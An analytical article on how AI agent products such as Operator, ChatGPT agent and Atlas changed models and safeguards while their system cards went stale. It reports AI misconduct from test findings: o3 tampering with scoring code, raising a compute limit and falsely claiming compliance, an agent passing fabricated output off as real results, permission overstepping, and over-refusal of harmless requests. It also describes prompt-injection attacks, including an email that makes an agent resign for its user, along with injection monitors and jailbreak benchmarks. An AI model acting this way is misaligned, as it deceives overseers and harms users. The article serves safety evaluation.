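# When an AI Agent's Model Changes and Its Safety Documentation Does Not

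## What a system card covers and how a product can change after it is published

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes the risks of a new model or product, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it built. Developers usually publish the card on launch day. They may later put a newer model in the product, retrain the existing one, or merge the product into another, while the original card stays online. Sometimes they publish a new safety document with the change, but sometimes they only mention it in the release notes or publish nothing about it.

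A gap between the system card and the product matters most for agent products, where a model takes many steps by itself, such as browsing, clicking, running code or writing a long report. A user can ignore a wrong answer in a chat window, but an agent can email the wrong person before the user notices the mistake.

### The model and the product around it

The underlying model is the trained AI model that a product runs on. The product also includes tools such as a browser, standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), requests for the user's confirmation, and monitors, which are separate programs that watch the agent and can stop it. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and runs its tools.

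Much of a product's safety can lie outside the model. OpenAI launched Operator, a browsing agent, in January 2025. Its model read screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, which exposed it to prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page, email or file are meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that these attacks succeeded against the trained model in 23% of 31 test scenarios. A separate monitor, which paused the agent when it detected a likely attack on the screen, caught 99% of 77 attempts in a different test set. OpenAI had raised that figure from 79% in one day by updating the monitor.

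Confirmation prompts look like part of the product, but the model determines when they appear. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 mistakes. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, but the prompts appeared in only 92% of the cases where they should have. That rate depends on the model's training, so replacing the model may raise or lower it even if nobody changes the confirmation feature.

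A company can also keep the model and change everything else. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The appendix compares the model's behavior in dots and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The new harness made little difference to the headline results. Severe misbehavior in simulated workplaces was rare in both products (0.84% in dots, slightly more in Codex), even though dots had its own confirmation policy. OpenAI also tested whether the agent keeps the permissions of one job separate from those of the next, which matters more for an always-on agent. When the testers increased the number of jobs between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, an increase that tests of one task at a time would have missed.

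### What goes into a card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) was an early proposal for documents of this kind. It recommended that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its test results for different groups of people, and its limits. The template includes the model's date and version near the top, along with an account of how that version differs from earlier ones, so that readers could check whether a model was the latest and match known bugs to the right version.

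"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, each a single model with a single job. A template built for these has no obvious place for a confirmation prompt or a monitor, so system cards for agents have to cover more. The Operator card describes the model's training and the work of outside red teamers (people whom a developer asks to attack its system) in twenty countries. It gives ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, then describes the product's safeguards at length: refusals, blocked websites, confirmations, the injection monitor, and "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked elsewhere.

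An addendum is a shorter document that extends an earlier card to a new model version or product. It reports new results for what changed and relies on older documents for the rest. When OpenAI moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on the newer o3, it published a five-page addendum to the o3 card rather than the Operator card (OpenAI, 2025). The page for the o3 card links to two product addenda, one for Operator and one for Codex (OpenAI, 2025). This approach saves the developer work, but a reader who wants the full safety account of Operator has to consult three documents.

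OpenAI also edits cards after publishing them. It added a section to the Operator card in March 2025, when it offered the model to outside developers through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call a model). The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log with six entries from its first four weeks, one of which corrects health scores from a misconfigured test.

When OpenAI opened a separate web page for ongoing safety results, it explained that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. That description fits system cards generally, so a developer does not break a promise merely by leaving an old card unchanged. The problem arises when the developer still presents the card as a description of the product people use today.

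### The ways a product can change

The most obvious change is a model swap, in which the developer replaces the underlying model and the product continues, as with Operator. Retraining a model under the same name is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's own cards show that this is routine. In the card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI cautioned that its comparison figures for models already in service came from their latest versions, so a name like GPT-4o covered a series of models.

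One release in August 2026 combined several kinds of change. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update card, free users of ChatGPT got a new default model, and paying users got a retrained GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for how much effort the model puts into a reply. Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, kept the July version. For a while, two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were both in service, and OpenAI distinguished them by month. Operator had a similar split in 2025, when the app moved to o3 and the API version stayed on GPT-4o.

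The reasoning slider can also change behavior while the model stays the same. OpenAI ran the August safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting, where most use happens, and the tests of dangerous capability at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the card has no refusal rates for the higher settings a subscriber can choose.

Changing the system prompt also does not change the model. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational.

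Finally, a company can merge one product into another. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent as a combination of Operator's browser and the report-writing of deep research, its research product, with a terminal and access to users' data sources added. After such a merger, an old card may describe a safeguard correctly but omit tools that the combined product has.

### Documented, announced and silent changes

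A documented change is one for which the developer publishes new safety test results. The August 2026 update is an example, because the developer published a card for it the same day. The results can also come after the change. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress. People used the new version for 24 days before OpenAI published an addendum on October 27 comparing its test results with those of the August 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

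An announced change is one that the developer makes public, usually in release notes, without new safety test results for the product. In its release notes for May 28, 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would make its responses easier to read, with fewer bullet points, and that a writing tool called canvas would be removed. The entry has no safety figures, so the change counts as announced only, unless such figures appear elsewhere.

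A silent change is one that the developer did not disclose at the time. This is the most serious label and the hardest to prove, because a developer that published no system card may still have disclosed the change in a blog post, a help page or a line in the release notes. Proving that a change was silent generally requires a later admission, or outsiders measuring a difference that no notice explains.

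These labels don't show whether the older document is stale. A document is stale if the developer still presents it as describing a product even though at least one of its safety-relevant statements is no longer true. This can happen even when a model swap is well documented, if the old page stays up unmarked. After a silent change, every statement in the card may still be true.

### The o1 card and the model that OpenAI released

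A system card can differ from its product on the day it is published. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering, on December 5, 2024. In the card published that day, OpenAI (2024) warned that figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and other factors. The card did not specify which checkpoint, or saved state of the model, each test had used.

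Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the Preparedness tests had run on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released model was better. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took this as an admission that OpenAI had tested one model and shipped another. The tests were meant to find dangerous capabilities before release, so it was not reassuring that the released model was more capable than the card implied. Mowshowitz also asked whether any of the tests covered o1 pro, a stronger variant. He sent OpenAI a draft on December 11 and had no substantive answer two days later.

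On December 19, OpenAI (2024) added a section on the scope of testing to the web version of the card. According to that section, the tests for disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) had used the version released on December 5, while the external red teaming and the Preparedness tests had used a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI said that the two checkpoints shared a base model and that the later training had improved how well the model followed formats and instructions. It judged that the earlier results still applied.

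The blog post's title overstates the problem, because Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that the refusal and jailbreak scores came from the weaker checkpoint. His complaint does hold for the dangerous-capability tests. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and the rating that cleared o1 came from a different checkpoint than the one users received. OpenAI's defense is plausible, but it rests on judgment rather than a rerun of the tests. It also concerns instruction following and answer formatting, and a model that does these badly will score below what it knows. Mowshowitz did not expect a retest to raise o1's rating to "high", and he is probably right, but no published figure shows how far apart the two checkpoints were.

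By the time OpenAI added the section, the card was out of date again. A footnote says that the card does not cover the improved o1 released on December 17 or any later update. The date at the top of the page remained December 5. OpenAI's next card of this kind, for o3-mini in January 2025, was better from the start because it named both the launched checkpoint and the near-final one, and specified which tests had used the near-final one.

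### Four questions to ask of a card

Whether a published card still describes a product comes down to four things that an outsider can try to check:

1. Which model does the document name, and which one runs?
2. Did the developer rerun the product's own safety tests?
3. Do the safeguards in the document still exist?
4. Does the document carry a notice that something has superseded it?

A model's name is weak evidence of which version is running, because different versions can share a name, as the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol do. A checkpoint label or release month is much better evidence.

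The product's own tests need separate attention because developers often reuse results from an older model's card. OpenAI did this openly for the first Operator. It reused GPT-4o's persuasion and cybersecurity ratings and ran new tests for biological risk and autonomy, the two areas it thought computer control could plausibly affect. Reusing results is reasonable for broad capability ratings but impossible for a confirmation rate, because a chat model that never buys anything doesn't have one.

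To confirm which safeguards are in place, a reader needs to check the live product, or at least its current help pages. The developer can remove watch mode or loosen a list of blocked sites without changing the model, and the refusal scores in the card would all still be correct.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists new cards alongside addenda and dated updates, including one for GPT-6 Luna dated October 29, 2026. Some older cards carry a banner, such as the one for o3 and o4-mini, where OpenAI tells readers that the system "is no longer in production" and points them to the current card. This is the notice readers need, but the same page dates the card to March 1, 2024, more than a year before OpenAI published it.

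## Operator's move from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. Four months later, it replaced Operator's model and published a new safety document the same day. OpenAI reran several of Operator's tests, and most of the scores improved a little. However, one of the published comparisons looks wrong, and some of the safeguards and ratings are not supported by new tests.

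### Operator at launch

Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and users followed it from a separate website. After each click or keystroke, its model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), received a new screenshot and reasoned about the next step. It continued until it judged the task finished or needed the user. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.1% on OSWorld, which tests tasks on a full desktop computer, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops, forums and other websites, CUA scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people.

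An agent with this failure rate needs a user nearby. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent handed control to the user to enter passwords or payment details, and it took no screenshots while the user typed them. OpenAI also trained it to decline some sensitive tasks, such as bank transactions and decisions on job applications.

### What the January card measured

In the Operator card, OpenAI sorted the risks by whether they come from a user's harmful request, a mistake by the model, or a hostile website.

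Refusal was the main defense against harmful requests. Operator refused 97% of test requests for illicit activities, 97% of those for prohibited financial activities, and all of those to search for sensitive personal data. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially cautious, so it complied with only 55% of the harmless requests in ChatGPT's standard refusal test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

The 92% confirmation rate comes from OpenAI's test for mistakes, which covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI also tested Operator on a separate set of synthetic examples of tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as banking, and it refused 94% of them.

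The prompt injection test used 31 scenarios, each of which had worked against some older version of the model. Without defenses, the attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios. Instructions in the prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%, or about seven scenarios. A manual review found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the monitor caught that one.

The 23% is mainly useful for comparing one version with the next. It does not estimate how often a hostile web page would succeed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose attacks that had worked before. For the same reason, the comparison can miss a weakness that only the newer version has.

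The monitor missed one attack in its test set, a borderline case that Operator had not fallen for. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. False alarms matter because users who see them constantly learn to click past them.

OpenAI also adapted two tests of dangerous capabilities to an agent that uses a screen and a mouse. The first measured whether Operator could help automate laboratory work. It succeeded on 1% of the tasks and had particular trouble reading long strings of letters. When testers asked for the first 60 letters of an Ebola genome, it found the right page in all ten attempts but never copied the sequence correctly. But it reached the upload stage on a DNA supplier's website in all ten attempts.

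The second test measured whether the model could acquire money and computing power by itself. Operator rented a server online in 60% of attempts, but it did badly at most tasks that involved editing code or using a terminal (a window for typed commands). OpenAI rated it "Low" in both areas. Both scores were low partly because the model handled on-screen text poorly, a problem that a better model might not have.

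### The new model and its scores

OpenAI switched Operator to a version of o3 on May 23, 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Pro subscribers worldwide received it that day. The OSWorld score rose from 38.1 to 42.9, and the score on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, rose from 12.3 to 62.2. VentureBeat also reported that the WebArena score rose from 48.1 to 62.9, but OpenAI's launch figure was 58.1, so the gain may have been about five points rather than fifteen.

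OpenAI trained the new model with the same datasets and techniques it had used for the old one, including examples of when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation. It then repeated the tests for harmful tasks, confirmations and prompt injection. The addendum gives these results:

| Test | GPT-4o Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.97 |
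| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Over-refusals in the test of agent tasks (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Falls for prompt injections (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

The drop in over-refusals is the clearest improvement. A developer can always reduce over-refusals by making a model more permissive, but here refusals of harmful tasks rose at the same time. The January card does not include the old model's 0.30 figure, so the addendum is the only source for both figures.

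Confirmations improved less. o3 failed to ask for confirmation in 6% of the cases where it should have, down from 8% with GPT-4o. It asked before every financial transaction in the test set, where users probably worry most about mistakes. OpenAI also checked nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found a "low level of residual risk", though nine is a small number for an agent that can read someone's email.

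The prompt injection result hardly changed. On a set of 31 scenarios, the difference between 23% and 20% comes to about one scenario.

### The jailbreak comparison is probably wrong

The January card gives Operator a score of 0.66 on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines harmful requests with well-known jailbreak techniques. A rise from 0.37 to 0.97 would be by far the largest safety gain in the addendum, but 0.37 is that card's score for plain GPT-4o, which OpenAI had included for comparison. OpenAI (2025) reported the same score for GPT-4o in the o3-mini card a week later.

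The two documents also use different metrics. In January, OpenAI used goodness@0.1, which measures how safely the model responds to the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request. The addendum uses not_unsafe, the share of the model's outputs that are not unsafe. It is much easier to score well on not_unsafe because weak attacks count too.

The simplest explanation is that someone copied GPT-4o's 0.37 from the January table into the wrong column. OpenAI could have rerun the old Operator on the new metric and happened to get the same number, but that doesn't fit the old Operator's January score of 0.66 against the most effective tenth of the techniques. A model's average safety against all the techniques can't be lower than its average against that tenth, so the old Operator should score at least 0.66 against all of them, assuming the same attacks and grading.

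On the same assumptions, the true gain is at most 0.31 and could be close to zero. The 0.97 for the new model is more believable, since OpenAI reported the same score for ordinary o3 on the same metric in April. So users of the new Operator were probably well protected against known jailbreaks, but the addendum does not show how much of this protection was new.

### Lower scores and missing comparisons

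The o3 version of Operator scored slightly lower than the GPT-4o version in three of the standard categories of disallowed content. According to OpenAI, it scored 98% for threatening harassment, 98% for sexual exploitation and 99% for sexual content involving minors, while the GPT-4o version scored 100% in all three.

These drops are small, and part of the cause seems to be o3 itself, which scored 98% on sexual exploitation without computer-use training. In the o3 card, OpenAI noted that its extremism category had only 30 prompts, so two bad answers were enough to lower another model's score to 93%. If the other categories are similar in size, a single answer could account for a drop of one or two points.

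In January, OpenAI also tested Operator on a harder, "challenging" set of requests, because recent models get close to full marks on the standard one. Operator, then running on GPT-4o, scored 92% overall but only 70% on sexual exploitation, its weakest category. The addendum has no results from this set, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether o3 does better in that category.

The lowest score in the addendum is 92%, for a category called "personal-data/semi-restricted". Ordinary o3 scored 100% on the same test, which suggests that adapting the model for computer use made it worse at protecting personal data in conversation. The addendum gives no figure for the old Operator. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it had redefined its personal-data categories in more detail since January, so the old and new results are not comparable.

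For a second category, "personal-data/restricted", OpenAI gives a different reason. It created that test after the first Operator launched, then changed its testing infrastructure to support o3-based models and could no longer run the test on the older model. The new Operator scored 100%, so this case is less worrying.

Both explanations are reasonable, and OpenAI deserves credit for leaving the cells empty instead of filling them with the old 100%. But the new model's worst result still has no baseline. The test of agent tasks, which are closer to what people used Operator for than questions typed into a chat, offers some reassurance because both versions refused every request to search for sensitive personal data.

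### What OpenAI carried over without a new test

OpenAI describes the prompt injection monitor as the "primary layer of defense" and says it did not change. The addendum has no new results for the monitor. There is a good argument for omitting them, since the monitor reads the screen and a malicious email looks the same whichever model Operator uses.

The argument has limits. OpenAI built the monitor's test set from attacks red teamers had tried on the old Operator, and people attacking o3 might find different ones. OpenAI measured the false-alarm rate on screens the old model visited in normal use, and a more persistent agent may visit others. The most useful number would be how many attacks get past both the model and the monitor. The manual review in January came close to measuring this for the old model, but OpenAI did not report a similar review in May.

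For several other safeguards, including those that limit mistakes, the addendum mainly refers back to the January card. OpenAI lists watch mode and the refusal of high-risk tasks as still active but gives no new figure for the 94% refusal rate, and it didn't repeat the trial of everyday tasks without safeguards. A more accurate model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it would also finish more of the tasks it starts, including those it has misunderstood.

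Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had rated o3's capabilities below "High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it gave the new Operator the same ratings. Its reasons were that the extra training was minimal and that Operator had no direct access to a terminal or coding environment. OpenAI also checked that Operator did worse than o3 on its biological tests, but it did not publish the scores.

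This reasoning is mostly sound. OpenAI had assessed o3 as a model that can browse the web and run code, so its rating should be a fair upper limit for a version with fewer tools. The reasoning is weaker on what a mouse and keyboard add. The two adapted tests had measured this in January, but OpenAI published no new results for either in May, even though the new model was better at using a computer. A browser can also give access to a coding environment. One of the January tasks required Operator to run an online notebook, a web page that executes code.

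The ratings are also hard to compare because OpenAI changed the framework between them. The January card used four levels and four categories. The o3 card was the first to use a new version, which has three tracked categories and does not include persuasion. Persuasion had been Operator's highest rating, at "Medium", and the addendum has no equivalent.

Finally, o3 has new problems that are described only in the o3 card. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount.

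Apollo's tests push a model strongly toward a goal, so they don't show how often Operator would do anything similar while ordering groceries. But a user relies on an agent's own account of what it did, and neither the January card nor the addendum includes a test of whether that account is honest.

### The API stayed on GPT-4o

OpenAI gave no reason for leaving the API version on the old model when it announced the addendum. For a time, "Operator" could refer to either of two models, which scored differently on nearly every test.

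Developers were less likely to be confused than readers of the safety documents. Developers bought the model under its own name, as OpenAI's *computer-use-preview* shows, and the version had a fixed date. Microsoft's *computer-use-preview* (2025) lists the same version, March 11, 2025, for its cloud customers. The new model in the app had no public version date, so the older one was easier to identify.

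The split under the Operator name lasted just under eight weeks, until OpenAI merged the app into ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of the GPT-4o version on April 22, 2026, and shut it down on July 23, 2026. Developers could therefore use that version for 14 months after the app dropped it, and for a year after Operator became part of ChatGPT agent.

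OpenAI could no longer run its newer personal-data test on the old model, which left that score missing, but it was still selling the model through the API, a setting it considered riskier in some ways. When OpenAI added the API to the Operator card in March 2025, it warned that developers could rewrite the system prompt, which makes jailbreaks easier, and could let the model control a whole computer instead of a browser, which makes a successful prompt injection more harmful. It also warned that developers could run the model at a scale that suits spam or fraud.

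### The four questions for the app and the API

The answers differ for the two versions during the weeks when both existed:

| Question | Operator app, from May 23, 2025 | API version |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the document name, and which one runs? | The January card names a GPT-4o model, but the app ran o3. The addendum names o3 without a version date. | The January card names a GPT-4o model, and the API ran one. |
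| Did OpenAI rerun the product's own tests? | Yes for harmful tasks, confirmations and prompt injection. No new results for the monitor, everyday mistakes or the two adapted capability tests. | It added red teaming for the API in March 2025, but published no new success rates. |
| Do the safeguards still exist? | Yes, according to the addendum. | Partly. The injection check carried over, but much of the oversight fell to developers. |
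| Is there a notice that something replaced the document? | No. | It did not need one while the model was in service. |

The January card went out of date for the app on May 23, 2025, but was still a fair description of the API model. The harm was limited because the new model did slightly better on most of the tests that OpenAI repeated, so someone who relied on the old card would usually have been a little too cautious. The main exception is personal data, where the old card shows a perfect score and the new model got 92% on a stricter set of categories.

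OpenAI could easily have added a notice to the Operator card. It called the card "a living document" at launch and extended it for the API in March. Yet a copy from July 2026 doesn't mention o3 or link to the addendum, which OpenAI attached to the o3 card instead. The launch announcement has a similar gap. Its text still describes a product that runs on GPT-4o's vision, although OpenAI put a dated note at the top when Operator merged into ChatGPT agent.

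## ChatGPT agent, Atlas and their replacement by ChatGPT Work

OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and published a full system card for it the same day. The card compares the new agent with both versions of Operator. OpenAI then released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and replaced both Atlas and ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work in the summer of 2026. It does not seem to have published a system card for either Atlas or ChatGPT Work.

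### The merger and the end of Operator

ChatGPT agent combined Operator, which could click and type on websites but not write a detailed report, with deep research, which could write reports but not log in to a site. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), many requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research. The new agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a text-only browser for simpler lookups, a terminal, and connectors that let it read from apps such as Gmail.

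OpenAI had offered Operator only to Pro subscribers, but it offered ChatGPT agent to Plus and Team subscribers as well. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger audience raised the overall risk.

Operator's own website stayed open for a few more weeks, during which Pro subscribers could use two OpenAI browsing agents with different models and risk ratings. OpenAI announced that the site would close in the launch post and in the new product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), but gave no date in either. OpenAI's help page, also titled *ChatGPT agent*, now says only that the Operator website is no longer accessible.

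### What OpenAI tested again

OpenAI describes the agent's model in the card only as a new one in the same family as o3, so the merger was also a model swap. It ran new tests of prompt injection, confirmations and forbidden tasks. For five of them, the card has results for both versions of Operator (higher is better in every row):

| Test | GPT-4o Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
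| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages (visual browser) | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching data in order to leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five tests. The one- or two-point differences may be noise, since OpenAI does not give the number of examples. The nine-point drop in refusing financial tasks and the eight-point drop on the harder data-theft test are more difficult to dismiss. In that test, hidden instructions tell the agent to find sensitive information and send it to the attacker. A third of these attacks succeeded, and ChatGPT agent could reach more of a user's data than Operator could.

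OpenAI fairly points out that the injection tests cover only the model, without the monitors and other safeguards around it. But the January card included a detection rate for Operator's injection monitor, and the new card includes none for the monitors in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also withheld details of the attacks that outside security firms had tried, so as not to help future attackers, but a detection rate would hardly have helped them.

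Other results were better. ChatGPT agent scored 99.6% for protecting "semi-restricted" personal data, compared with 92% for the o3 version of Operator on what appears to be the same test. It asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also introduced a harder test of disallowed requests, with long conversations that resemble real use. The agent scored higher than ordinary o3 in all 11 categories, although it scored only 80% for threatening harassment. The card has no Operator scores on this test.

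The confirmation figures show why a developer should rerun old versions on new tests. OpenAI first reported rates of 92% and 94% for the two versions of Operator, but the new card lists 90.8% and 92.1% for them. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though presumably it changed the test or the grading. A reader who compared the agent's 91% with the old 94% would see a drop of three points, but the drop within the new card is about one.

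OpenAI took the same care when it replaced its hacking challenges with a harder set, on which models score roughly 30% to 50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set to keep the comparison fair. It was less careful with deep research, the other half of the merger. OpenAI had made the multilingual test's grading stricter since testing deep research, but it left the older scores unadjusted and noted that they would be about 3% lower under the new grading.

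SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the agent, found a worrying case in which the agent failed to install a piece of biology software, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as real results from the software. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a prompt injection could not steal data from it, restricted the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets, and kept watch mode for sensitive sites. It openly stated that it might revisit each of these decisions, but a reader would need a later notice to know whether the safeguards were still in place.

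### Why the biological and chemical rating became "High"

In May 2025, OpenAI rated the o3 version of Operator below "High" for biological and chemical risk, partly because it had no direct access to a terminal. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision precautionary.

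The agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models on questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median PhD scientist. It did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology questions. SecureBio found that it performed at about o3's level unless a task required finding and combining several sources. On ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

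Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that the merger itself added to the risk. The agent may not have known much more biology than o3, but it was better at looking things up. A rating for the model without those tools could have missed the added risk.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with only search engines and similar resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so a small or moderate one remains possible.

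OpenAI's main argument for the higher rating was that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several increases in capability that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. The same argument applies to safety addenda. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can truthfully report little change every time, even when the product has become very different from the version described in the original card.

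The "High" rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI applied them to all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out content about biology and passed it to a second model, which checked whether the response was safe to show. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of the biology content, and the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found seven widely applicable jailbreaks in early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all of them.

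The agent also seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, instead of searching, running code and reasoning at length. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. OpenAI reported this in the card as an "apparent change" in how the agent worked, and rightly kept the low scores in with that explanation. SecureBio could spot the change because the agent's behavior was so obviously different, but a smaller change could have altered the scores without anyone noticing.

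### Which model ran ChatGPT agent until 2026?

ChatGPT agent was in service for about a year. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times in that period, but it is unclear whether the agent's model changed too. The card gives no version date for the model and refers to it only as "ChatGPT agent".

The agent's release notes have only two entries, one for the launch and one, dated August 8, 2025, announcing that the agent is available on Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI's general *ChatGPT release notes* do not mention a new model for ChatGPT agent in any entry from August 27, 2025, onward, although they include details as minor as a Snake game that some users see while an image loads.

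The AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, appears at first to show that the model changed. Each entry covers one product and has about 40 fields in six groups: the product, the company, the technology, the agent's autonomy, its interaction with websites and other systems, and safety. Most answers link to a source and an archived copy. Under model specifications, its *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5, and GPT-4o, but not the o3-family model in the card.

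However, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry has the same list. These are almost certainly the chat models users could select at the time, so the list doesn't show that any of them ran the agent. It probably dates from the four weeks between November 12, 2025, when OpenAI added GPT-5.1 to ChatGPT, and December 11, when it added GPT-5.2.

The two entries also have the same text about memory, which creates a contradiction in the ChatGPT agent entry. According to one field, the agent can access past chats and saved memories, but according to another, OpenAI turned memory off for the agent at launch. OpenAI may have lifted the restriction, but more likely the index's compilers used ChatGPT's answer for both products.

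For ChatGPT agent, the index lists a dedicated system card, outside biological testing and an agent-specific bug bounty program. For ChatGPT itself, it found no specific documentation page and took the safety information from the GPT-5 card. So ChatGPT agent was better documented, at least at launch, than the much more widely used product it was part of. But each entry describes a product at one time and has no field for when a model was added or removed.

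There are reasons to suspect that OpenAI replaced the agent's model. In the launch post, it promised regular improvements and wrote that it was already training a better version of the slideshow feature. OpenAI also retires chat models within months, so it would be surprising if it had kept one agent model for a year. But it has not since confirmed a replacement, and there is no outside measurement of a difference, so the case does not qualify as a silent change. Users in the spring of 2026 could not tell from OpenAI's documents whether the results from July 2025 still applied.

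### Atlas put the agent in the user's own browser

OpenAI released Atlas for macOS on October 21, 2025. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, announced a preview of agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. ChatGPT agent used a remote browser on OpenAI's servers, but the agent in Atlas acted in the user's own browser, where the user might already be logged in to email or a bank account.

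According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, this agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, use saved passwords, or read or write ChatGPT's memories. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent did not use their existing logins.

A system card would normally describe such limits and report tests of them, but the release notes contain no test results. The ChatGPT agent card is only a partial substitute, because OpenAI published it three months before Atlas and its browser tests covered an agent that ran in a different environment.

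### The retrained agent of December 2025

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced in the blog post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that it had recently given all Atlas users a retrained agent model with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI explained that an automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from the ones that succeed. It drafts an injection, and a simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond, returning a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

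OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show outsiders. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not come up in human red teaming or in reports from outside the company.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

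OpenAI says its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, and ChatGPT agent did so before 99.9% of high-stakes messages in the July tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent in the example asked. An agent that mistakes an attacker's instructions for the user's might also treat the email as already approved. If so, a confirmation rate measured on ordinary tasks would overstate how well the user is protected during an attack.

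OpenAI has good reason to release a patch like this without waiting for a system card. Once it knows that an attack works, any delay leaves users exposed to criminals who might discover the same attack. A full card takes time to prepare. For ChatGPT agent, one outside group spent two weeks testing the biological safeguards. Detailed results might also help attackers find weaknesses. Software developers commonly fix a security flaw before publishing the details.

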